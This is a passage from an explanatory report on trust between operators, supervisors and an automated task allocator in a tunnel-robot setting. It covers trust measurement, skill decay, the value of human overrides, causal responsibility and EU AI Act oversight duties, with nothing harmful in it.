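Only the correlation between the supervisor's trust and machine trust compares the supervisor's assessment of operators with the machine's. The two assessments may still measure different things, because machine trust estimates how likely an operator is to succeed at a task, while a supervisor may also care whether the operator admits mistakes.

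Studies that measure this correlation are hard to find. Nearly all the research is about people's trust in machines, so it provides no direct evidence about how supervisors and allocators judge operators. It does show how trust ratings behave, which matters for interpreting any correlation involving them.

### Why similar judgements can correlate weakly

If the supervisor rated the same operators again a week later, some ratings would change for no good reason. The *reliability* of a set of ratings is the correlation between two such rounds, provided that the operators themselves haven't changed. (This is a property of the ratings and has nothing to do with how reliable the allocator is.) Noise in either set of ratings pulls the correlation between them towards zero:

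observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6. Machine trust draws on hundreds of recorded segments and has a reliability of 0.9, while the supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.40. With the same reliabilities, a true correlation of 1 would appear as about 0.67.

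Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by 0.67 recovers the true value of 0.6, but only if the reliabilities are correct. If the supervisor's reliability were 0.7, the true correlation would be about 0.50. Reducing the noise is safer than correcting for it. Averaging four ratings per operator would give a reliability of 0.8 if their errors were independent, and would raise the observed correlation to about 0.51.

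The formula doesn't account for the uncertainty that comes from having few operators. With 20 operators, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.05 to 0.72. With 100, it runs from 0.22 to 0.55.

A narrow range of operators also lowers the correlation. Here are two sets of estimates, out of 100, for five experienced people:

| Operator | Machine trust | Supervisor's trust |
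|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 92 |
| B | 91 | 93 |
| C | 92 | 90 |
| D | 93 | 94 |
| E | 94 | 91 |

The estimates never differ by more than three points, yet their correlation is −0.1. If a trainee joined with scores of 40 and 42, the correlation would rise to more than 0.99, although nobody's opinion of the first five had changed. In a less extreme case, the correlation might be 0.6 among all the job applicants. If the plant hired only people whose machine trust scores varied half as much as the applicants', the correlation among those hired would be about 0.35.

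Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*. Twenty people each drove a simulated rescue robot on five runs. Ten controlled all switching between manual driving and the robot's own navigation, and the other ten shared this control with the fuzzy-logic allocator from the earlier robot trials. Average trust in the robot was 4.39 out of 5 without the allocator and 4.71 with it. Trust did not correlate significantly in either group with the share of time that people let the robot navigate by itself.

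The ratings were so close to the maximum that they varied little, which makes any correlation with them hard to detect. With ten people in a group, a correlation had to be about 0.65 or stronger to reach significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The trust questions covered the robot as a whole, and Chiou and colleagues suggest that people who worked with the allocator may have been rating its switching more than the robot's navigation.

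A delay can completely hide the relationship between two sets of estimates. Suppose an operator's success rate follows a repeating four-week pattern of 90%, 80%, 70% and 80%. The allocator's estimates match the rate each week, but the supervisor's are a week late, at 80%, 90%, 80% and 70%. The correlation between the two sets of estimates is zero, but shifting the supervisor's a week earlier would raise it to 1.

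People also differ in how their trust responds to events. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants chose how far apart the robots should spread. A wider spread made the search faster but less likely to detect each survivor. Participants reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points, and if they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused to prompt them. The researchers fitted models to each person's first full session and tested the models on the second.

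They then sorted people into three groups by how their trust changed:

- 59.2% were "ambivalent", with trust that faded at about the same rate after good and bad performance.
- 32.6% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to gain it.
- 8.2% were "optimistic", quick to gain trust and slow to lose it.

These percentages fit a sample of 49 people rather than 51, and would make the optimists a group of only four. Still, in the fitted models, the optimists' trust responded to performance roughly ten times as strongly as the ambivalent group's. The pessimists' trust responded weakly and in the opposite direction, which may mean that the model describes them badly. A single correlation between trust and performance across all these people would describe none of the groups well.

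The models also worked best when they included different lengths of past performance. The best length was 90 seconds for the ambivalent and optimistic groups and 120 seconds, the longest period tried, for the pessimists. A supervisor's trust in an operator probably develops over weeks, so these periods don't apply to the tunnels. But a researcher there should still check whether the supervisor's trust and the allocator's decisions are based on the same period of work.

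A questionnaire at the end of a session can miss rapid changes in trust. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for predicting trust from signals such as heart activity, breathing, brain activity and eye movements, along with button clicks and background surveys. Twelve people checked a simulated system's reports of troop movements and rated their trust in it, giving 2,304 observations. The model accounted for about 64% of the variation in trust on trials not used to fit it. Those trials came from the same 12 people, so the method might work less well for a new supervisor.

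The correlation may also be low because the supervisor gives a general rating while machine trust concerns one task. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied this difference in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, using 32 participants, a real household robot and a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched either two successes or two failures, then rated their trust in the machine for other tasks and answered a general questionnaire about trust.

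General trust correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust for tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstrations, but at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust for a different category. For example, someone who watches the household robot pick up a bottle learns more about whether it can pick up a can than about whether it can cross a room. Showing people only successes or only failures probably spread their ratings widely, so the correlations could be lower among operators who all do fairly well.

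Suppose a supervisor's general trust in the operators correlates at 0.55 with the supervisor's trust in their driving on flooded segments, and that trust in their flooded driving correlates at 0.8 with machine trust for those segments. If nothing else connects general trust with machine trust, the two will correlate at 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. A better comparison would use the supervisor's estimate of how many of the next ten flooded segments each operator would complete, since the allocator estimates the same quantity.

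### Trust and actual reliability

People do notice large differences in how good a system is. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students decide whether products were faulty by judging the length of bars on a screen. The students first worked alone, at a skill level corresponding to about 81% correct answers. They then had an aid that recommended passing or rejecting each product. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the others. After 80 practice trials, trust in the better aid averaged 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.53 for the worse one.

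Trust may follow changes in the same system less closely. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust did not differ between the groups at any point, but people's dependence on the aid followed its reliability. They had evidently responded to the change, but the trust ratings alone would not have shown this.

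Sometimes trust has no reason to change. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, had people monitor four simulated drones that looked for soldiers. Each person worked at four levels:

- **Manual:** the drones found soldiers, and the person classified them as friendly, enemy or neutral.
- **Advice:** the drones also suggested a classification.
- **Consent:** the drones filled in a classification for the person to confirm or change.
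- **Veto:** the drones recorded the classification, and the person could change it afterwards.

This veto level corresponds to level 7 of the ten-level scale, so it gives the machine more authority than the veto level in the tunnels does. Among the 41 people in the analysis, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four levels (p = 0.262). The level did affect other results: people correctly identified 84% of targets at manual and 89% at consent, and workload was lower at consent and veto. But the drones were about 92% accurate at every level, so people whose trust depended on that accuracy should have given similar ratings throughout.

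Rebensky and colleagues also counted how often people took photographs themselves, as a sign that they did not trust the drones to find everything. The count did vary with the level (p = 0.039) and was highest with advice. This evidence is weak, because the overall test of both trust measures gave p = 0.06, and people may take more photographs simply because they have time. The researchers also removed six people with extreme trust ratings or photograph counts, which narrows the range and tends to weaken any correlation with trust.

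How closely trust follows performance may depend on what else the person is doing. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots with Varied Levels of Autonomy*, Nam and Li found that trust was more closely related to performance when people only monitored a group of robots than when they also steered it. If this applies to allocation, a separate supervisor's trust in the allocator could be better founded than the trust of an operator who is also driving.

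### Trust and reliance

In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students who trusted the aid more after practice were more likely to follow its recommendations to pass a product (r = 0.31). Trust did not correlate significantly with following its recommendations to reject one. A correlation of 0.31 means trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in behaviour.

Much of the correlation probably came from combining the two aids in one calculation. Students trusted and relied on the better aid more, and the difference between the group averages would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.25. The relationship between trust and reliance may therefore have been very weak among students with the same aid. Noise could be part of the reason, since each student rated trust with a single answer on a five-point scale.

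The students' behaviour didn't fit the common theory, also described in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Their confidence in their own work did not correlate with how far they followed the aid. They also trusted the worse aid less than they trusted themselves (2.53 against 3.48), but still took some of its advice and did worse than they had alone. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treated the aid as a teammate whose opinion deserved some weight, whether or not it was good.

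People may also consider more than overall trust when deciding whether to delegate. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala et al., 2019) describes an online game in which 400 participants could either let a partner decide where to send a drone or lose points by taking control. Half believed the partner was a robot and half believed it was another person, though it was always software. Participants who believed they had a human partner trusted it more but did not delegate to it significantly more often (p = 0.32).

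Among participants with a robot partner, overall trust alone predicted delegation less well than a model that also included the robot's perceived ability, its perceived appetite for risk and the participant's own preference. Participants who preferred the riskier option delegated more when they thought the robot preferred it too. Similarly, a supervisor might trust an operator's driving but hesitate to give them manual control near the pipes because they tend to rush. A machine's measure of trust in the operator would not account for that tendency if it were based only on past successes.

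More recent work describes other reasons for relying on something without trusting it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students reported low trust in AI systems, citing false information, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. *Transparent systems, opaque results* points out that when a task gets harder, people may rely on automation more because they find the task difficult, but trust it less because it makes more errors.

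The correlation also depends on when the researcher measures trust and which behaviour counts as reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general inclination to trust did not predict their reliance on AI, so it uses each person's trust rating from after the previous decision. According to *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers who trust partly automated driving are likely to leave it on and also to monitor the driving less. A study that recorded only whether the automation was on would miss the difference in monitoring.

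Trust can still be relevant to behaviour. Nam and Li found that operators changed the level of autonomy when their trust in the robots was low. But a supervisor who reports little trust in the allocator may accept most of its choices anyway, so the plant should count overrides directly to find out how many there are.

### Reading agreement and trust together

Trust in operators and agreement about levels can be weakly correlated even without noise. Suppose the supervisor and the allocator both give each segment to whichever driver seems more likely to succeed. They agree on the machine's chance of success, which varies evenly from 60% to 95% across segments.

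If the supervisor and the allocator both put every operator's chance of success between 85% and 90%, they can disagree on a segment only when the machine's chance is also in that range. That range covers 5 of the 35 percentage points that the machine's chance spans, or about 14% of segments. Even if they ranked the operators in opposite orders, a correlation of −1, they would still agree on at least about 86% of segments.

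Now suppose the supervisor rates every operator 15 points lower than the allocator does. The correlation between their ratings is 1, but they disagree whenever the machine's chance of success falls between the two ratings, so they agree on only 57% of segments.

An experiment by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured both agreement and trust, though this was people's trust in the system that advised them and not in operators. Twelve engineering students searched simulated buildings for threats. At each of 40 sites per mission, software recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first, which would protect the searcher but take extra time. Each student completed a mission with each of three versions:

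- One assumed that the student weighed safety against time as it did.
- One learned the student's priorities from their choices but kept its own when making recommendations.
- One learned the student's priorities and adopted them.

Students trusted the version that adopted their priorities more than either of the other two (p = 0.001 and p = 0.014 on the questionnaire after each mission). They also agreed with its recommendations more often (p = 0.003 and p = 0.009). This supports the idea that different priorities can cause disagreement, and that matching them can raise both agreement and trust.

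Bhat and colleagues expected trust and agreement to correlate, but they reported only the averages for each version. Both averages can rise even if the students who agreed most weren't the ones who trusted most. The result also doesn't mean that the adaptive version gave better advice by any standard except the students' own priorities.

For the tunnels, the most useful combination is agreement about levels with the correlation between the supervisor's trust in the operators and machine trust.

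| | High trust correlation | Low trust correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | **Suggests:** similar information, weights and thresholds. **Rival explanation:** both use the same flawed records, or the supervisor has seen the allocator's scores. **Next measurement:** hide the scores and compare both sets of estimates with results. | **Suggests:** different information or weights for judging operators, which rarely affect the choice of level. **Rival explanation:** noisy ratings, very similar operators or chance matches. **Next measurement:** repeat the ratings with a wider range of operators, and correct agreement for chance. |
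| **Low agreement** | **Suggests:** similar information and weights for judging operators, but different thresholds or error costs. **Rival explanation:** they disagree about the machine or the terrain. **Next measurement:** compare their estimates of the machine's success on each segment, then give both the same error costs. | **Suggests:** different information about the operators, or different weights. **Rival explanation:** the supervisor is inconsistent in both ratings and choices. **Next measurement:** have the supervisor repeat both, then give both parties the same information. |

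No fixed number separates high from low. For trust ratings, as for agreement, a reasonable benchmark is how closely two supervisors match each other.

In the tunnel example, agreement of 40% and a trust correlation of 0.40 appear to put the case in the bottom right cell. Correcting for noise raises the correlation to 0.6 and moves the case towards the bottom left, where different thresholds are a likely cause. This fits the earlier table of choices, in which the allocator's stricter threshold accounted for 40 of the 60 disputed segments. But with only 20 operators, the confidence interval is wide enough to include both cells. Repeated ratings would reduce the noise but wouldn't solve this problem, so the plant also needs ratings of more operators, perhaps from other sites.

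## Skill, responsibility and overrides once the system is in use

The allocator estimates an operator's ability, but over months of use it also changes that ability, because an operator who drives less gets less practice.

### How less control leads to less skill

Suppose a tunnel operator succeeds on 85% of segments and needs to drive 40 a month to maintain that rate. Every ten segments below 40 lower that month's success rate by one percentage point. The allocator assigns the operator 40 segments when it estimates the success rate at 85%, and ten fewer for every percentage point below that. Then a few unlucky results lower the estimate to 84%.

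| Month | Segments assigned | Success rate at month's end | With at least 20 manual segments | With at least 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| 2 | 30 | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| 3 | 20 | 81% | 81% | 85% |
| 4 | 0 | 77% | 79% | 85% |
| 5 | 0 | 73% | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 0 | 69% | 75% | 85% |

The estimate of the operator's skill was too low only at the start. After that, the operator really was getting worse, so a calibration check would not reveal the problem. Enough scheduled manual work stops the decline, but a minimum of 20 segments only slows it.

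Practice leads to more failures when the machine is the better driver. If the machine would succeed on 90% of the practice segments and each failure costs 100, then 40 segments of practice cost 200 a month. But suppose that once a month the machine hands over control beside a pipe, where a failed takeover costs 2,000. By the sixth month, having an operator who succeeds 85% of the time instead of 69% saves an average of 320 a month. The plant could reduce the cost of practice by scheduling it on wide, dry segments, though this would improve the operator's driving in floods less.

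Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automating most of a job leaves the operator with the tasks that engineers could not automate and the tiring work of monitoring. Operators no longer practise during ordinary work but must still step in at rare, crucial moments, so they need more training than before. An allocator that responds to performance can keep reducing practice, whereas fixed automation reduces it only once.

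Some of the best recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After AI assistance was introduced, their detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall.

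Experiments with learners suggest that the effect of AI on learning depends on the kind of help it gives. In one that Yao describes, high-school students with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades in mathematics practice but 17% lower grades in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints improved practice grades without lowering exam grades. Evidence from call-centre workers also counts against a general loss of skill. When their AI assistant went down, those who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it.

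Yao's study followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. Each standard deviation of apparent AI use was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. Users who had qualified for the elite contests showed no clear slowdown. Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as solving more problems at the first attempt, so some users who appeared to rely on AI may just have practised differently.

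None of this measures operators under an allocator, but the loop requires only that skill fades without use and that the allocator responds to the fading. People at sea already worry about losing skill. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 maritime professionals and students, recorded fears that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic for themselves.

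### Do people overrule software well?

A supervisor who notices an operator getting rusty can override the allocator and assign more manual work. An override can use information the allocator lacks, or it can replace a good choice with a mistake. The number of overrides isn't enough to tell which is happening, since well-informed and biased supervisors both have reason to override often.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied this problem in 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs. A test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. Introducing the test increased new workers' job tenure by about 25%. The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, and adjusted for the number possible in each applicant pool.

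Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. Some passed-over applicants were hired later, which allowed a more direct check. Among them, greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows about 12% longer, than the reds whom managers had hired ahead of them. Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so a yellow hired after every green had declined would wrongly count as an exception. But the result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. They also found no sign that workers hired as exceptions produced more per hour, although they had output figures for only a quarter of the workers.

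In a second test, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and judges overrode it in 18% of cases. The researchers counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

A judge may override an algorithm just to release more people, which reflects a different threshold for release. To separate this from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Because courts had assigned cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate a risk group's overall misconduct rate from the results of judges who released nearly everyone in it.

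On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

More and less skilled judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A tunnel supervisor who insists on manual control everywhere the day after a collision may be overreacting in the same way.

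These studies give good reason to doubt that a typical override helps, but the 90% figure should not be applied to the tunnels. The judges usually decided from a written report before seeing the defendant, and the hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. A tunnel supervisor watches the same operators every day and soon sees the results. The bail algorithm's designers had also tested it on local defendants, while the tunnel allocator may have very little data on flooded segments.

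In the tunnels, unlike in bail and hiring, an override can also affect the operator's later skill. Giving a segment to a rusty operator may raise the cost of that segment but improve the operator's driving next month. A segment-by-segment comparison would count this override as an error.

### An override policy

Suppose an override saves *g* when the supervisor's reason is sound and loses *l* when it isn't. Overrides for that reason are worth allowing if the share that are sound is above *l* / (*g* + *l*). If "the passage is blocked" saves 20 when true and loses 2 when false, it needs to be true only 9% of the time. If "the operator looks tired" saves 3 or loses 4, it needs to be right 57% of the time. It therefore makes sense to judge overrides by the reason for them:

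1. **Record the reason.** The supervisor picks one from a short list, or adds it afterwards in an emergency.
2. **Compare outcomes.** When both levels are safe, software grants a random half of the requests and keeps the allocator's level for the rest. The supervisor can exempt any request before the draw, and an order to stop the robot always takes effect.
3. **Allow discretion where it has helped.** Overrides for reasons with a good record take effect without a draw. If the same fact keeps proving useful, engineers add it to the allocator's inputs.

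Overrides meant to give an operator practice need a separate category, and the plant should judge them by the operator's later performance.

Comparing individual supervisors takes much longer than comparing reasons. With the earlier standard deviation of 29 per segment, measuring a saving of 5 with a standard error of 2 takes about 840 requests. A supervisor who makes 20 requests a month for a given reason would need three and a half years to reach that number, while ten such supervisors together would need just over four months. With an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges were skilled but could not reliably tell which ones.

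Questioning supervisors only when they override the allocator could make them too ready to accept its choices. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations from an algorithm increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. The plant should therefore also review a sample of the choices that supervisors accepted.

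### Who is responsible when the operator had little control?

When a robot hits a pipe at the veto level, the operator may be formally in charge but have had almost no influence on what happened. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, separate *role responsibility*, the duties a person must answer for, from *causal responsibility*, the person's real contribution to the outcome. They measure the latter as:

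responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the action taken and *Y* is everything the automation measured, inferred and chose. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of uncertainty about the action that remains once we know *Y*.

Suppose the machine proposes left and right equally often, and the operator can accept a proposal or send the robot the other way. If the operator departs from left and right proposals equally often, the measure gives:

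| Proposals the operator follows | Operator's causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

The measure captures an operator's influence but not its quality, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would also score 100%. Because it averages over many cases, it can't show who caused a particular accident. It also assumes that the people and the system stay the same over time, which the practice loop makes doubtful.

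Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students who sorted rectangles into intact and defective items with help from a classifier. They varied how accurate the students and the classifier could be, and calculated how much responsibility a student would have when making the best use of both sources.

| Student | Classifier | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
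|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The gap was largest when less accurate students had the accurate classifier. They contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and would have done better by just following the classifier. A high score can therefore be a sign of bad overrides, so a plant shouldn't try to maximise it.

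Douer and Meyer's 2018 model treats approval and veto alike because it assumes the human always gets to decide. In the tunnels, an objection may come too late to change the robot's choice. Calculating the measure from what the robot did would account for this.

It seems fair for responsibility to follow control. The operator should answer for the choices that the autonomy level left open, and the supervisor for overrides. Whoever set the allocator's costs, limits and warning times should answer for the level it chose. The law may not divide responsibility this way, and Douer and Meyer warn that it may hold a person fully responsible for an outcome they could barely affect.

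### What happens when the system removes choices

An operator who can pick only the machine's option has a causal responsibility of zero under this measure. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to that situation. In an online experiment, 274 participants watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. They then had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions, but simulated AI support made one, two, four or all six selectable.

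In the first nine of the ten scenarios, exactly one action saved the drone, and it was always among the options offered. People with a single option were therefore almost always right, and they also decided faster. Accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six options.

People with one option felt less autonomous than all the other groups, and they found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did. On a seven-point scale, the gap in perceived autonomy between people with one option and those with six grew from about 0.45 after the first scenario to 0.88 after the ninth. The gap in meaningfulness grew from about 0.3 to 0.7. Motivation, which the researchers measured by asking whether the task was fun, did not differ significantly.

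Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more accurate decisions. But everyone learned after each scenario whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made people feel more in control, and the finding doesn't show that autonomy improved their decisions.

The performance gain depends on the AI never leaving out the right action. With a less reliable system, people given one option could not have avoided its mistakes. The experiment also lasted about 40 minutes, so it can't show whether the growing loss of meaning would eventually affect the work. For the tunnels, it would be worth testing whether offering two plans at the approval level preserves operators' sense of autonomy, and how much it reduces accuracy.

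### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that allocate tasks to workers based on individual behaviour or evaluate their performance. The Act could well cover an allocator that uses machine trust to decide how much an operator drives.

Article 14 requires designers to make effective human oversight of such systems possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. In the tunnels, a supervisor would need to see when the allocator's estimates are unreliable and have enough time to change the level. Without the exemption in the override trial, a plant that blocked overrides at random could breach this duty.

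These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), an amending regulation postponed the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but left the human oversight obligations unchanged. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the start date is August 2028.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law is still unclear on how much oversight counts as effective. It also cites a review of more than a hundred papers in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A supervisor with an override button might satisfy the Act without improving the allocations, so the plant still needs to compare outcomes.

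### What to monitor in service

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour as one of eight core functions in a design for power grids, railways and air traffic. Using an allocator also requires monitoring the people it affects.

| What to monitor | How to check it | Possible problem |
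|---|---|---|
| Drift in the estimates | Compare predicted and actual success each month, separately for wet and dry segments and after any equipment change | The operator, machine or tunnels have changed |
| Override rates | Count overrides by reason, supervisor and operator | The allocator lacks information, or supervisors have stopped checking it |
| Unequal treatment | Compare manual work and overrides among operators with similar results | Some operators get fewer chances to practise |
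| Time since manual practice | Record each operator's last manual segment of each type | Skill may have faded, and the estimate may be out of date |

A falling override rate may mean that the allocator has improved or that supervisors have started to accept everything. Occasional simulator exercises in which the allocator's choice is clearly wrong would help to distinguish the two. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that software show people patterns in their own decisions, which could include a supervisor's record of overrides.

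Operators with identical scores can be treated unequally even if the allocator gives them the same level. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more closely than others. In the tunnels, a supervisor might accept manual control for one operator and override it for another with the same record.

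The scores may also reflect earlier treatment. Two operators could both start at 85%, and six months later the unlucky one in the practice example would be at 69%. Comparing only their current scores would make the difference in manual work look fair, so the plant should also check how much practice each has had since the start. The practice records should separate flooded segments from dry ones, because an operator who drove yesterday may not have driven through water for months.
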